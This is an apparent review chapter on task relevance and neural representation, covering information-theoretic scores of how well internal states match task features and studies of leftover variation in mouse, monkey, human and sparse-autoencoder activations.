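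An agent needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to new environments than to pursue new goals in the old one, because it must also learn which features cause which. Richens and colleagues reach this conclusion by combining their theorem with an earlier result by Richens and Everitt about agents that adapt to changes in their environment. Suppose the rough walls in a maze smell of pine because they are made of pine boards. A rat that stays in this maze can pursue any goal by knowing that roughness and the smell go together. If someone might spray pine scent on the smooth walls, the rat also needs to know that the scent doesn't make a wall rough.

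### Running a maze and learning it

A longer time span often adds features to the list because what the system finds out now can help it later. Suppose a maze has eight arms and food is always in the same one. A rat that has learned the maze only needs to know how to get to that arm. While the rat is still learning, a record of which arms it has already tried is also relevant. If it never repeats an arm, it will find the food in 4.5 visits on average, but if it forgets and chooses at random each time, it will need an average of eight.

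A feature that is useless today may also be worth remembering for tomorrow. Suppose a lid covers the maze today and the experimenter will remove it overnight. The texture of the walls is worth nothing to the rat today and 3 units tomorrow. But it is worth remembering only if the walls will be the same tomorrow and the rat won't be able to feel them again before choosing. An analyst who wants to add a feature because it may be useful later should therefore be able to say when it will be useful and why the system couldn't get the information then.

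Over a long time span, variability in a state can help a system learn without carrying information about the environment or representing any feature. Baker and colleagues cite proposals that neural activity should be somewhat noisy because the brain can learn which variations improve its performance. They also mention the "lottery ticket hypothesis" about artificial networks, which holds that it helps to start training with many different structures because some will turn out to be useful.

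### Survival as the broadest goal

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a way to measure what matters for survival. They define a system's *semantic information* as the information about its environment that it needs in order to continue to exist. They identify it by scrambling correlations and observing what happens to the system:

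1. Choose a system, an environment, a time span and the probabilities of their starting conditions.
2. Let the system and environment interact, and measure the system's *viability*, or how well it has maintained itself, at the end.
3. Start again with the correlations between system and environment destroyed, as if each system had been moved to a randomly chosen environment. The drop in viability is the total value of the information.
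4. Try destroying only some of the correlations. Find the version that keeps the least information without changing the viability. The information that remains is the semantic information.

If we swap rocks between fields, they are just as likely to be intact a year later, so their correlations with their fields have almost no value. Hurricanes moved to other warm seas will be much the same an hour later. But birds moved to an unfamiliar forest won't find the food they hid for the winter, and more of them will die within the year. The effect also depends on the time span, since moving the birds would make little difference to their survival over an hour if they could easily go that long without food.

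The last step separates relevant from irrelevant information. Suppose a system has one bit of information about which of two places contains food, and 1,000 bits about other things that don't affect its survival. Scrambling can remove the 1,000 bits without harm, so only one of the 1,001 bits is semantic information.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulate an agent in the middle of a row of five locations, one of which contains food. The agent knows exactly where the food is, which amounts to 2.32 bits. But it can eat food in its own location or in the ones on either side, so to survive it only has to know whether the food is within reach, at the far left or at the far right. That takes 1.37 bits, so only about 60% of what the agent knows about the food's location is relevant to its survival.

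Shea rules out "something that promotes fitness" as the content of a frog's state. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure is compatible with this, because it uses survival to select the relevant information without making survival the content. On their account, the content of a bird's memory is the probabilities it implies for where the food is hidden, after scrambling has removed everything irrelevant to survival.

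In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to simulated foragers. Each forager moves at a constant speed and uses up energy. It detects food up to 4 units away, turns towards it, and collects it when within 1 unit. Sowinski and colleagues made the foragers turn in slightly wrong directions and increased the error in 200 steps. They ran 10,000 simulations at each step and measured how long the foragers lived.

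Small errors made almost no difference. Beyond a certain point, lifetimes fell sharply. The reason is geometric. A forager that sets off towards food 4 units away will pass within 1 unit of it as long as its direction is wrong by no more than about 14.5 degrees. With larger errors, it sometimes misses. If r is the distance at which the forager can collect food and R is the distance at which it can detect it, the critical amount of noise is

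η = (1/π) arcsin(r/R)

Here η is the largest possible error as a fraction of half a turn. For r = 1 and R = 4, η is about 0.08. The forager then gets log₂(1/0.08), or about 3.6 bits, of information about direction each time it detects food. At this level of noise, the detours should shorten its life by no more than about 4%, so further precision would extend its life very little. The threshold was the same at six speeds and for four ways of searching.

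If the forager could collect food from 2 units away, it could be wrong by up to 30 degrees and would need only about 2.6 bits. The amount of food also matters, because a forager that moves fast enough through a rich environment finds enough food by chance to live almost indefinitely without sensing anything. Even when the goal is always survival, the relevant features and the precision required depend on the system's body and surroundings.

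However, Sowinski and colleagues scrambled only information about the direction of the nearest food, and left other correlations aside to make the calculation manageable. The study therefore doesn't show that direction is the only thing that matters to a forager.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that scientists still have to choose the measure of viability, the time span, and the boundary between system and environment. They suggest that one could choose the boundary and time span that give the most semantic information. They also note that more than one answer may be correct. If an animal knows about two equally good sources of food but can reach only one in time, it can lose either piece of information without harm. The measure then implies that the animal needs to know about one source or the other, but does not determine which one its memory represents.

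Describing the task as survival also leaves out some of an animal's tasks. When a male spider approaches a female who will eat him, information about her location lowers his chance of survival. An analyst could treat a population of spiders as the system instead, but the description would then be about the population's survival rather than the male's.

### Does a wide enough task make everything relevant?

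The criterion excludes nothing when applied to a collection of every conceivable task, because every feature is relevant to some task in it, as we saw with representations meant to serve "many tasks". It may seem that the same will eventually happen if the analyst can keep widening the task.

This is not true of every broad goal. The foragers needed only a rough direction to their food, and the rat with food on the ground didn't need to know about the maze at all. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) gives another example. Small simulated creatures had to catch falling blocks of one size and avoid blocks of another, and the most successful were the most likely to leave descendants. After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 populations had produced creatures that never made a mistake. Some of these had only two internal on/off elements besides their sensors and motors. In a similar task, creatures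 with ten internal elements carried only about 0.6 bits of information about features such as the blocks' size and direction, beyond what their sensors supplied at that moment. Albantakis points out that this may be because the world was so simple, and that an observer has to choose the features before measuring how much information the creatures carry about them.

A more careful version of the objection is that real environments are complex enough that almost anything might affect a rat's survival one day. Wall colour might matter if a predator were harder to see against black walls. But the benefit of tracking it may be tiny. Suppose tracking a feature is worth 3 units of energy on one day in a thousand, or 0.003 units a day on average. If maintaining the neurons that track it uses 0.01 units a day, the rat is better off without them.

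Those demands must come from building and running a brain, because the minimum energy physically needed to acquire information is far too small to explain them. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a hamburger that provides a million joules and is equally likely to be in either of two places. If a system can visit only one place, one bit of information about the hamburger's location gains it half a million joules on average. At room temperature, acquiring that bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

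Saying only that a feature is relevant is less informative when the task is wider. An analyst who studies survival should report how much each feature contributes and how small a contribution they are willing to ignore. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method can help because it also gives the best viability a system can achieve with each amount of information. The analyst could look for the information needed to preserve 99% of a system's viability instead of all of it.

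Engineers who build general-purpose systems face the same problem. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), even an agent meant for diverse tasks needs to model only the properties relevant to its purpose. But someone still has to decide which tasks to include. There is not yet a theory of collections of tasks, and Baker and colleagues mention work on training systems for several tasks at once as a step towards one.

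Without such a theory, each method depends on its own assumptions about the collection. Grimm and colleagues let the analyst choose the policies and value functions. Richens and colleagues use goals that refer to the situations in a fixed environment, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert replace the collection with a single measure of viability. An analyst can't use any of these methods to determine how often a wild rat needs to climb, or whether escaping from a cat and escaping from a dog are one task or two. So two researchers who both call the rat's task "survival" may arrive at different features, and they can find out why only if each has listed the activities they included and how often they assumed the rat would need them.

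## Measuring the match and interpreting the variation left over

An analyst with a list of relevant features can measure how well an internal state matches it. The match can be poor because the state carries too little information about the features, or because much of its variation is unrelated to them. Pohl and colleagues define a score for each problem, and a third for testing whether some other feature explains the extra variation.

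### Sensitivity, specificity and invariance

*Sensitivity* is the share of variability in the relevant features, taken together (s), that an observer could read from the internal state (r). *Specificity* is the share of variability in r that s accounts for.

Sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)

Specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)

Sensitivity and specificity both range from 0 to 1. A sensitivity of 1 means that the state determines the features exactly, and a specificity of 1 means that the features determine the state exactly. When specificity is below 1, the *leftover variation* is H(r|s), the uncertainty about the state that remains once an observer knows the features.

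When neurons carry the same number of bits about two features, dividing that number by each feature's entropy can distinguish the features. The neurons that fired in a maze's two rough-walled left arms carried one of the two bits about location and the only bit about texture, so their sensitivity is 0.5 for location and 1 for texture. This doesn't show that they represent texture, because their sensitivity is also 1 for "left side or right side", a coarser version of location, and coarse features are easier to capture in full.

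A low specificity tells the analyst that something else affects the state, but not what. To test a suspect, the analyst picks another feature, n, and calculates how *invariant* the state is to it:

Invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s)

The fraction is the share of the leftover variation that n accounts for. The invariance is 1 if n accounts for none of it and 0 if n accounts for all of it. A state with an invariance of 1 can still correlate with n if the correlation comes entirely through s.

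Actual disputes about what a state represents often depend on whether its response is invariant to other features. Parts of the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, respond to the number of items a person perceives, whether by sight or hearing. But Pohl and colleagues also describe a brain-imaging study in which the number that a patch of cortex responded to most strongly depended on the items' size. The area may therefore represent a mixture of number and size.

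Doctors define "sensitivity" and "specificity" differently from this report. The hypothetical face area responds to all 45 faces and 5 outlets in a set of a hundred pictures. By the medical definitions, its sensitivity is 100%, because it responds to every face, and its specificity is 91%, because 50 of the 55 other pictures produce no response. By the definitions used here, both scores are about 0.76.

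### One state, three task descriptions

Suppose an internal state in a rat's brain consists of four independent on/off signals, each on half the time, so the state's entropy is four bits. Two of the signals together encode which of four maze arms the rat is in, one encodes the texture of the nearest wall, and one is random. An analyst scores the state under three task descriptions. The third, survival, adds whether the air smells of a predator, a one-bit feature that the state carries no information about.

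| Task description | Relevant features | Sensitivity | Specificity | Variation that looks like noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | location (2 bits) | 2/2 = 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2 bits |
| Finding food, with climbing allowed | location and texture (3 bits) | 3/3 = 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1 bit |
| Survival | location, texture and predator odour (4 bits) | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1 bit |

The rat is the same in every row, but its texture signal looks like noise when the task is navigation and not when the task is finding food. Baker and colleagues warn that analyses often treat unexplained variation as noise even though it may reflect features that are irrelevant to the task or that nobody measured.

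Invariance helps the analyst who chose navigation interpret the two leftover bits. Texture accounts for one of them, so the invariance to texture is 0.5. Predator odour accounts for neither, so the invariance to odour is 1.

Adding a feature to the list can never lower the specificity, because the longer list still accounts for everything the shorter one did and the state's entropy stays the same. An analyst can therefore make variation stop counting as noise just by widening the task. Sensitivity offers some protection, since it falls when the added features are ones the state carries no information about, as it did for survival, but not when the state happens to carry them. Choosing the task description with the highest scores would therefore be circular, since any state scores perfectly on a list of exactly the things it tracks.

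The scores also depend on the experimental conditions. If the experimenter blocks two of the four arms, location has only one bit of entropy and the state has three, so the specificity for navigation falls from a half to a third. Pohl and colleagues report a real example, in which neurons that respond to sound had higher specificity when the sounds followed natural patterns. They don't conclude that natural conditions are always better, because experimenters often need unnatural ones to separate features that normally occur together.

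### Scoring real recordings

A decoder's accuracy estimates sensitivity. To estimate specificity, researchers fit an *encoding model*, which predicts the internal state from the features. As with decoders, the result is a lower limit, because the model may be too simple. For example, a neuron that fires at both ends of a corridor and stays silent in the middle may have zero correlation with distance along the corridor, even if distance completely determines its firing. A straight-line model would then treat all the neuron's activity as noise.

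Most encoding studies report the share of variance explained instead of the share of entropy, since variance is much easier to estimate. The two can differ widely. Suppose a neuron fires ten extra spikes when the rat is on the left and one extra spike when the wall is rough. The two features are independent, and each is present half the time. Side accounts for 25 of the 25.25 units of variance, or 99%, but only one of the neuron's two bits of entropy, so the specificity is 0.5. An analyst who looks at variance will hardly notice the texture signal, though it is perfectly reliable.

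Some researchers leave random variation out of the denominator and divide the information about the chosen feature by all the information the state carries about the stimulus. In the four-signal example, location would then score 2/3 instead of 1/2, because only the texture signal would count against it. This measure is narrower, so a reader needs to know which denominator the analyst used.

### Ripe apples and the features left off the list

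Pohl and colleagues use apples to illustrate their warning about omitted features. A person looks at apples and decides whether to eat them while a researcher records brain activity. In the variety the researcher bought, the red apples tend to be ripe and the green ones unripe. Some of the activity depends only on colour. If the researcher never considers colour, this activity will look like a representation of ripeness.

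Suppose first that every ripe apple is red and every unripe one is green. The activity's sensitivity to ripeness is then 1, and no analysis of these data could reveal the mistake. The researcher needs apples whose colour and ripeness can differ, so suppose they find a variety in which 40 of 50 ripe apples are red and so are 10 of 50 unripe ones. The sensitivity to ripeness drops to 0.28, which might still pass for a weak representation of ripeness. To check, the researcher can hold colour fixed:

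Conditional sensitivity = I(s;r|n) / H(s|n)

Here s is ripeness and n is colour. Among apples of the same colour, red or green, the activity is the same whether or not the apple is ripe, so the conditional sensitivity is zero. The invariance to colour is also zero, because colour accounts for all the variation that ripeness doesn't.

This case matters for anyone who counts only task-relevant features. If the task is to eat ripe apples, someone who already knows which apples are ripe gains nothing from knowing their colour. An analyst who measures only the shortest list of features sufficient for the task will therefore measure ripeness and leave out colour, the feature needed to expose the error. The analyst should measure features beyond those the task requires, even if the task limits which ones are candidates for the content.

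### Movements in the mouse cortex

When a laboratory task requires an animal to make one particular movement, such as licking a spout, researchers have often assumed that its other movements barely affect brain activity, or that they happen at random times and their effects cancel out when averaged over trials. Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019) tested both assumptions in *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*. They trained 11 mice to grab a pair of handles, notice whether flashes or clicks came from the left or the right, wait a second, and lick the spout on that side for water. They imaged activity across the upper surface of the cortex while cameras and other sensors tracked the mice's movements.

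They then fitted a linear encoding model with three groups of variables: the task, including the stimulus and the mouse's choice; the movements the task required; and all the other movements they had measured, such as whisking. The whole model predicted 41.2% of the moment-to-moment variance in activity.

| Group of variables | Variance it predicts alone | Variance that only it can predict |
|---|---|---|
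| Task | 17.6% | 2.9% |
| Instructed movements | 17.3% | 3.6% |
| Uninstructed movements | 38.3% | 17.8% |

A model with only the task variables would have left about 82% of the variance unexplained, and an analyst might have called it noise. Adding the uninstructed movements explained a further 23.8% of the total variance, more than a quarter of that supposed noise. Imprecision in individual pixels can't account for all of the remaining 59%, because the processing had removed that sort of noise and the activity at 500 randomly chosen pixels predicted almost all the activity at the others. Something must therefore have made distant parts of the image vary together, but we can't tell from the experiment what it was.

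Averaging across trials didn't reliably remove the effect of movements, because mice made many of them at about the same point in each trial. Uninstructed movements could account for roughly 83% of what the task variables explained. Musall and colleagues found that average activity in a frontal area that helps control licking rose smoothly through the second half of the trial, as it might if a decision were building up. When they separated the contributions, the task accounted for the rise during the stimulus, uninstructed movements for much of the rise during the wait, and licking for the final part.

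The amount of leftover variation can also change without any change in how neurons respond. Musall and colleagues followed four mice through ten weeks of training. Activity became less variable from trial to trial, but the estimated effect of each uninstructed movement on the cortex stayed about the same. The mice were making fewer of these movements, and at more predictable times. Without video of the mice, an analyst might have concluded that the cortex had learned to suppress noise.

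The same pattern appeared in recordings of more than 13,000 single neurons, where task variables alone predicted 12.3% of the variance and uninstructed movements alone 32.6%. Movement-related activity even appears in the visual cortex of mice in the dark with no task.

It is less clear what this activity represents. It might come from commands to the muscles, internal copies of those commands, the feeling of the movement, or changes in arousal that accompany it. Musall and colleagues think arousal is not the main explanation, because different movements went with activity in different areas and at different delays. Whether the information is relevant again depends on how the task is described. To lick the correct spout, a mouse doesn't need to know how it is holding its hind legs. But if its task is to tell whether something has moved in front of it, knowing about its own movements could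 help, because they also shift the image on its retina.

### The same film on different occasions

A common way to measure noise is to repeat a stimulus and see how much the responses differ. This works only if the animal is also in the same condition each time. When responses to the same stimulus change gradually over hours or weeks, neuroscientists call this *representational drift*. It seems to conflict with the idea that the visual cortex represents the world stably.

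Sadeh and Clopath (2022), in *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, analysed public recordings of mice repeatedly watching the same 30-second film. The mice saw it in two blocks more than an hour apart, with 10 showings per block in one dataset and 30 in the other. Sadeh and Clopath correlated the activity of neurons in the primary visual cortex across showings, second by second. Responses were less alike between blocks than within them, as drift would produce, but they differed most between showings where the mouse's pupil size, which increases with arousal, had also changed most. In mice whose behaviour changed little between the blocks, the responses stayed fairly stable, so the passage of time seems to have contributed little.

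If behaviour affected the neurons' responses by turning them up or down, it should most affect the neurons that respond most reliably to the film. Sadeh and Clopath found no such relationship, which fits better with behaviour adding a separate signal while the film's influence stays much the same.

The link between pupil size and drift was weaker in the dataset with more showings, perhaps because the mice's behaviour also changed within each of the longer blocks. The recordings cover only hours, so drift over days or weeks may have other causes.

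### Place cells that seem unreliable

Sometimes the analyst chooses the right kind of feature but measures it from the wrong reference point. According to Pohl and colleagues, some place cells track an animal's position in the room, while others track its position relative to a reward or a landmark.

Suppose a rat runs around a circular track with eight equally likely positions, and the reward is equally likely to be at either of two opposite positions on each lap. A cell fires only when the rat is one position short of the reward. An analyst who records only the rat's position in the room will find two places where the cell fires on half the visits. The cell's entropy is 0.54 bits, and the rat's position in the room leaves 0.25 bits unexplained, so the specificity is about 0.54 and nearly half of the cell's variability looks random. If the analyst instead measures the rat's position relative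 to the reward, the specificity is 1.

The analyst could also keep the original measure of position and add the reward's location as a second feature. This would explain the firing equally well, but it would suggest that the cell represents the two features separately. The cell actually responds to one combination of them, and it carries no separate signal about the reward's location that a decoder could read while the rat is elsewhere on the track.

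A similar problem arises when the state concerns another time, as when place cells fire in sequences that correspond to positions further along the route. If a decoder is fitted to the rat's present position, these sequences will show up as errors. Suppose the decoder puts the rat in exactly the right place nine times out of ten, and two metres too far along the track on the tenth. Its average error is 20 centimetres, the same as that of a decoder that is always wrong by 20 centimetres. The average therefore can't distinguish an imprecise record of where the rat is from a precise one that occasionally switches to positions ahead. Researchers can tell them apart by examining the individual errors, especially if the decoded positions move forward along the available paths, one after another.

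### The errors of sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study language models also have to interpret leftovers. A language model processes text in small pieces and produces a long list of numbers, the activations, for each piece at every layer. A *sparse autoencoder* learns a large dictionary of patterns and tries to rebuild each list of activations by adding up just a few of them. Researchers hope that each pattern corresponds to something people can recognise, such as a topic or a grammatical role. The part that the autoencoder fails to rebuild is its error:

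error = activations − reconstruction

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined this error in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1. They collected about 247,000 sets of activations from ordinary text, used 150,000 of them to fit a linear regression that predicted the error from the activations, and tested it on the rest. Depending on the autoencoder, the regression predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the error. A separate regression predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's overall size. The autoencoders evidently failed to capture some of the same things repeatedly.

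Predictability means something slightly different here than it does in the brain. Both terms in the formula for the error depend only on the activations, so the error contains nothing random, and a complicated enough formula could predict all of it. Engels and colleagues were surprised that a linear formula could predict so much. Repeated trials wouldn't help either, because a language model that reads the same text twice produces the same activations, apart from tiny numerical differences. All the leftover variation reflects something about the text, how the model processes it, or how the autoencoder was fitted.

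In the middle layers, as the dictionary grew, the part of the error that the linear regression could predict shrank, while the part it couldn't predict stayed about the same size, provided the autoencoder used a similar number of patterns at a time. Engels and colleagues then trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, against 59% for the other, and its patterns were somewhat easier to interpret. This suggests that the predictable part contains more features that the original dictionary hadn't learned yet.

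When Engels and colleagues replaced the language model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model got worse at predicting text. Adding back either part of the error recovered some of the lost performance, roughly in proportion to the size of the part. The error therefore contains information that helps the model predict text, even where nobody can say what that information is about.

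*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains how a recognisable feature can end up in the error. It shows mathematically that even the best dictionary can leave out a feature that varies widely while the dictionary's patterns are inactive. A feature that is active only when another one is active is instead partly mixed into the other feature's pattern. Suppose the dictionary has a pattern for dogs but none for labradors, a fifth of the dogs in the text are labradors, and the missing labrador signal has a strength of one. Ignoring the labradors gives an average squared error of 0.2 whenever there is a dog. Mixing a fifth of the labrador signal into the dog pattern lowers the error to 0.16, because the gain on the labradors outweighs the small loss on the other dogs. The best dictionary therefore has a "dog" pattern that also slightly represents labradors. An analyst who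 looks for missing features only in the error will miss this one, because it is partly hidden in a pattern that seems to have another meaning.

An autoencoder can also look for patterns in what it has not yet reconstructed. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one that picks a pattern, subtracts it, and repeats the process on what remains. Each step improves the reconstruction, and the process helps the autoencoder extract features that tend to occur together, such as "labrador" and "dog".

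However, a large error isn't always evidence of hidden structure in the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that some of the error comes from the fitting. For example, some patterns in the autoencoder's dictionary may never become active, which makes the dictionary effectively smaller than it appears. The error also seems to level off above zero as dictionaries grow, but researchers haven't established why.

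### Finding out where the variation comes from

These cases suggest several explanations that an analyst should consider before calling leftover variation noise.

| Possible source | How to check |
|---|---|
| Features of the environment that the analyst left out | Add them to the encoding model and test it on new data |
| Movements, arousal or attention | Film the animal, measure its pupils and running, and add these to the model |
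| A feature measured from the wrong place or time | Refit the model with positions relative to rewards and landmarks, or with past and future positions |
| Changing expectations | Add the outcomes of recent trials, and see whether the pattern changes with the task |
| A model that is too simple or has too little data | Try a more flexible model, and see whether anything predicts its errors |
| Faults in the measurement | Repeat the recording with a signal that can't reflect neural activity |
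| Random variation within each neuron | Repeat the trials under conditions as constant as possible, and see whether neurons vary independently |

Repeated trials show how much of the variation the stimulus can't explain, but they don't show that this remainder is random, as the mice watching films illustrate. An analyst can come closer to isolating the random part by comparing only trials in which the animal also behaved the same way.

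Added predictors can show that the variation has a source, but a model with enough variables can fit anything, so the analyst has to score it on data not used to fit it. When Musall and colleagues shuffled their variables and scored the model this way, it predicted almost nothing. Overlap between predictors is harder to deal with. In their experiment, the time since the start of the trial predicted a good deal of activity by itself, but leaving it out made almost no difference because other task variables predicted the same activity. A careful report gives both a variable's score on its own, which is the most it could contribute within such a model, and the loss from removing it, which is the least.

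*Variability shared across units* can reveal a common source even when the analyst cannot identify it. The analyst can split the recorded neurons into two groups, subtract what the known features predict, and use the remainder in one group to predict the remainder in the other. This would fail if the neurons varied independently. Whether variability is shared also matters to any later stage that averages over neurons. If 100 neurons each have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, their average has noise of only 0.1. If they also share a fluctuation with a standard deviation of 0.5, the noise in the average rises to 0.51, and averaging more neurons will never bring it below 0.5. But if the fluctuation pushes half of the neurons up and half down by the same amount, it cancels out of the average and does not affect a signal carried there.

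A shared fluctuation may come from the equipment or the tissue. Imaging picks up changes in blood flow and small movements of the brain as well as neural activity. Musall and colleagues checked for these artefacts by recording from mice with a fluorescent protein that doesn't respond to neural activity. The movement-related signals they had found did not come from the artefacts.

Shared variation can be informative even when it looks like the most damaging kind of noise. Suppose an animal has to judge whether a striped pattern leans left or right. If its neurons sometimes all shift as they would for a slight lean to the right, later stages of processing can't distinguish this shift from a real lean. Lange and Haefner (2022), in *Task-induced neural covariability as a signature of approximate Bayesian learning and inference*, propose that such fluctuations can reflect the animal's expectations,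 whereas the usual view is that attention should reduce them. On this theory, the neurons' activity combines information from the image with what the animal already believes. An animal that expects a lean to the right will therefore show some of the activity that a real one would cause, and because its expectations vary from trial to trial, this activity will too. The theory predicts that these fluctuations will grow as the animal learns the task.

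Lange and Haefner find support for this in existing recordings from several tasks and brain areas, though they describe the evidence as initial. If they are right, the same variation both lowers the state's sensitivity to the pattern on the screen and carries information about what the animal expects. That expectation doesn't help in an experiment that shows the patterns in random order, but it probably would outside the laboratory, where one event often leads to another.

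### When averaging is the right choice

Averaging over many flashes is still a good way to learn how a brain area typically responds to a flash, since the differences between individual responses don't matter for that question. Musall and colleagues found that average activity in the primary visual cortex came mostly from the task, even though movements dominated from moment to moment. An analyst could therefore have correctly determined whether the area distinguishes left from right flashes without filming the mice. But the average can't be used to measure how specific the area is to flashes, because averaging removes most of the variation that would lower the score.

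For other questions, researchers want to study the leftover variation and must subtract the average to see it. Two brain areas that both respond to a flash will rise and fall together even if neither influences the other. Ito, Brincat and colleagues (2020), in *Task-evoked activity quenches neural correlations and variability across cortical areas*, therefore removed the average response to the task before measuring how brain areas vary together. They analyzed electrode recordings from six areas in each of two monkeys and brain scans of people doing seven tasks. In both, variability and correlations mostly fell during the tasks. The average correlation between areas dropped by about 0.04 in each monkey, and the variance in the human scans was about 2% lower during the tasks than in the pauses between them. Ito and colleagues argue that reducing shared background activity leaves more room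 for information about the task.

Some of the variation in a brain's activity is surely random. Pohl and colleagues don't expect any real neural response to reach a specificity of 1, since arousal, motivation, mind wandering and noise within neurons all affect it. No test can prove that the remaining variation is random, because an untried predictor might explain it. But an analyst can reasonably stop looking for predictors when the remaining variation is independent from neuron to neuron and plausible new predictors no longer improve the model on new data. Stopping sooner is fine if the claim is only that the state carries information about location.

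Finding the source of the variation doesn't make it part of what the state represents either. Suppose the analyst of the four-signal rat discovers that the seemingly random signal switches on and off with a ventilation fan. Location, texture and the fan together account for the whole state, so its specificity to all three is 1. Under the task-relevance criterion, the state still doesn't represent the fan unless knowing about the fan would help the rat with the task as described. An analyst who took the task to be navigation can still claim that the state represents location, but should describe the other two signals as irrelevant to navigation, not as noise.

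## Checking by changing the task and by intervening on the state

An encoding model can show how much of an internal state's variation correlates with a rat's location, but not whether the state tracks location because the rat's task requires it. The neurons might vary with location whatever the rat is doing, and later stages of processing might not use their activity. Analysts can change the task in the same surroundings and see whether the state changes. They can also alter the state without changing the task and measure whether performance changes.

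### One display, two questions

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, trained two monkeys to report either the main direction of motion or the main colour in a display of moving coloured dots. On each trial, a mark at the centre of the screen showed which feature to report, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. The strength of the motion and of the colour varied at random, so the irrelevant feature could point to the correct target or the wrong one.

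Both monkeys' choices depended strongly on the relevant feature and only weakly on the other. One popular explanation is that the brain filters out the irrelevant feature before it reaches the areas that make the decision. To test this, Mante and colleagues recorded from the prefrontal cortex, in and around an area that helps select eye movements. They collected 388 responses from single neurons and 1,014 from small clusters of neurons.

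Most neurons varied with several things at once, including the motion, the colour, the question and the coming choice. The researchers therefore looked for the pattern of activity across the population that went with each one, and measured how far the activity moved along each pattern. Irrelevant motion moved the activity nearly as far along the motion pattern as relevant motion did. Strong irrelevant motion moved it further than medium-strength relevant motion, but had almost no effect on the choice, while the medium-strength relevant motion had a large effect. A weaker signal therefore can't be the reason the monkeys ignored irrelevant motion.

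The result for colour was the same in one monkey. In the other, the colour signal looked much like the choice signal, and Mante and colleagues could not rule out early filtering. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) used a different method of analysis in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* and again found both relevant and irrelevant sensory information. It is less certain how fully the irrelevant signal persists, because an analysis that models how the task variables influence one another finds some suppression in monkeys doing this task.

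To see how a brain could ignore information that has reached the decision area, Mante and colleagues trained an artificial network on a similar task, specifying the right answers but not how to find them. In the trained network, activity can rest anywhere along a line, and its position on the line records the evidence so far. Motion and colour both push the activity off the line, so just after the push it carries information about both features, whichever question is being asked. The activity then drifts back to the line, and the question determines where it lands. Suppose the motion pushes with a strength of 2 towards the right-hand target, and the colour with a strength of 3 towards the left-hand one. The activity returns to the line 2 units further to the right if the question is about motion, and 3 units further to the left if it is about colour.

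On a motion trial, an analyst can decode colour from these neurons, in a brain area involved in the decision, even though colour is no use to the monkey on that trial. Colour becomes relevant if we define the task more broadly as answering whichever question comes up, because the monkey needs it on colour trials, much as wall texture was useful only on days when there was no food on the ground. Depending on how we define the task, the same recordings can look like a failure to discard irrelevant information or like a sensible arrangement for an animal that has to be ready for both questions.

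### Signals that shrink when they stop mattering

In other experiments, the irrelevant signal does fade. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, showed two monkeys pictures that varied in shape, from a "bunny" to a "tee", and in colour, from red to green. There were three tasks:

- judge the shape, and look to the upper left or lower right;
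- judge the colour, and look to the upper left or lower right;
- judge the colour, and look to the upper right or lower left.

The task changed once the monkeys were getting at least 70% right. Nobody told them which task was in force, so they had to work it out from their rewards.

In the lateral prefrontal cortex, decoders recovered shape less accurately during the colour tasks, and colour less accurately during the shape task. A decoder fitted to colour in one colour task also worked in the other. The two colour tasks required different eye movements for the same colour, so a decoder that was picking up the planned movement instead of the colour should have failed in the other task.

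The monkeys quickly noticed when the targets changed, but took much longer to discover whether shape or colour now mattered. As they discovered that the task was about colour, the accuracy of the colour decoder rose from 64% to 69%, and that of the shape decoder fell from 53% to 49% (chance was 50%). These changes are small, but they followed the monkeys' apparent belief about the task, which the researchers estimated from activity before each picture appeared. Just after the switch, the monkeys seem to have still been trying to do the shape task. An analyst who relied on the experimenter's description, in which shape became irrelevant the moment the task switched, would instead conclude that the prefrontal cortex briefly represented an irrelevant feature.

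The result also depends on which brain area is recorded. The relevant feature was again stretched relative to the other in the frontal eye fields and the parietal cortex, but not in the anterior inferior temporal cortex, which is part of the visual system. Tafazoli and colleagues suggest that this area represents the picture faithfully whatever the task. Someone who had recorded only there might have concluded that the task did not affect what the monkeys' brains represented.

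It isn't clear why irrelevant features faded more here than in the experiment with the dots. Tafazoli and colleagues suggest that suppressing them may help an animal learn, by limiting which signals the feedback can change. That would help monkeys that had to rediscover the task more than monkeys that had a cue on every trial. Noise and energy use in the brain may matter too. Stroud, Wojcik and colleagues, in *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations*, study how these constraints and task performance together shape a circuit's encoding of relevant and irrelevant stimuli. Suppressing an unneeded signal has less benefit when neural activity uses little energy.

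Castaldi, Piazza and colleagues (2019) found a similar result for number in people. In *Attentional amplification of neural codes for number independent of other quantities*, they scanned volunteers who attended to either the number of dots in an array or the dots' average size. Activity along a route from the visual cortex to the parietal cortex varied with number in a way other quantities did not explain, and attending to number amplified this signal. Shea's argument that such states represent number relies on what an animal has learned in the past, but the number signal also responds to a person's current task.

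Pohl and colleagues point out that a signal may still be a good candidate for a representation even if it comes and goes with the task, because a brain might represent a feature only when it has to. They think a signal that is strongest when the feature matters may even be a hint that the brain uses it. A signal that stays the same across tasks is harder to interpret, because this test can't distinguish a general-purpose record that serves many tasks from a by-product that serves none.

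### Maps that bend towards a goal

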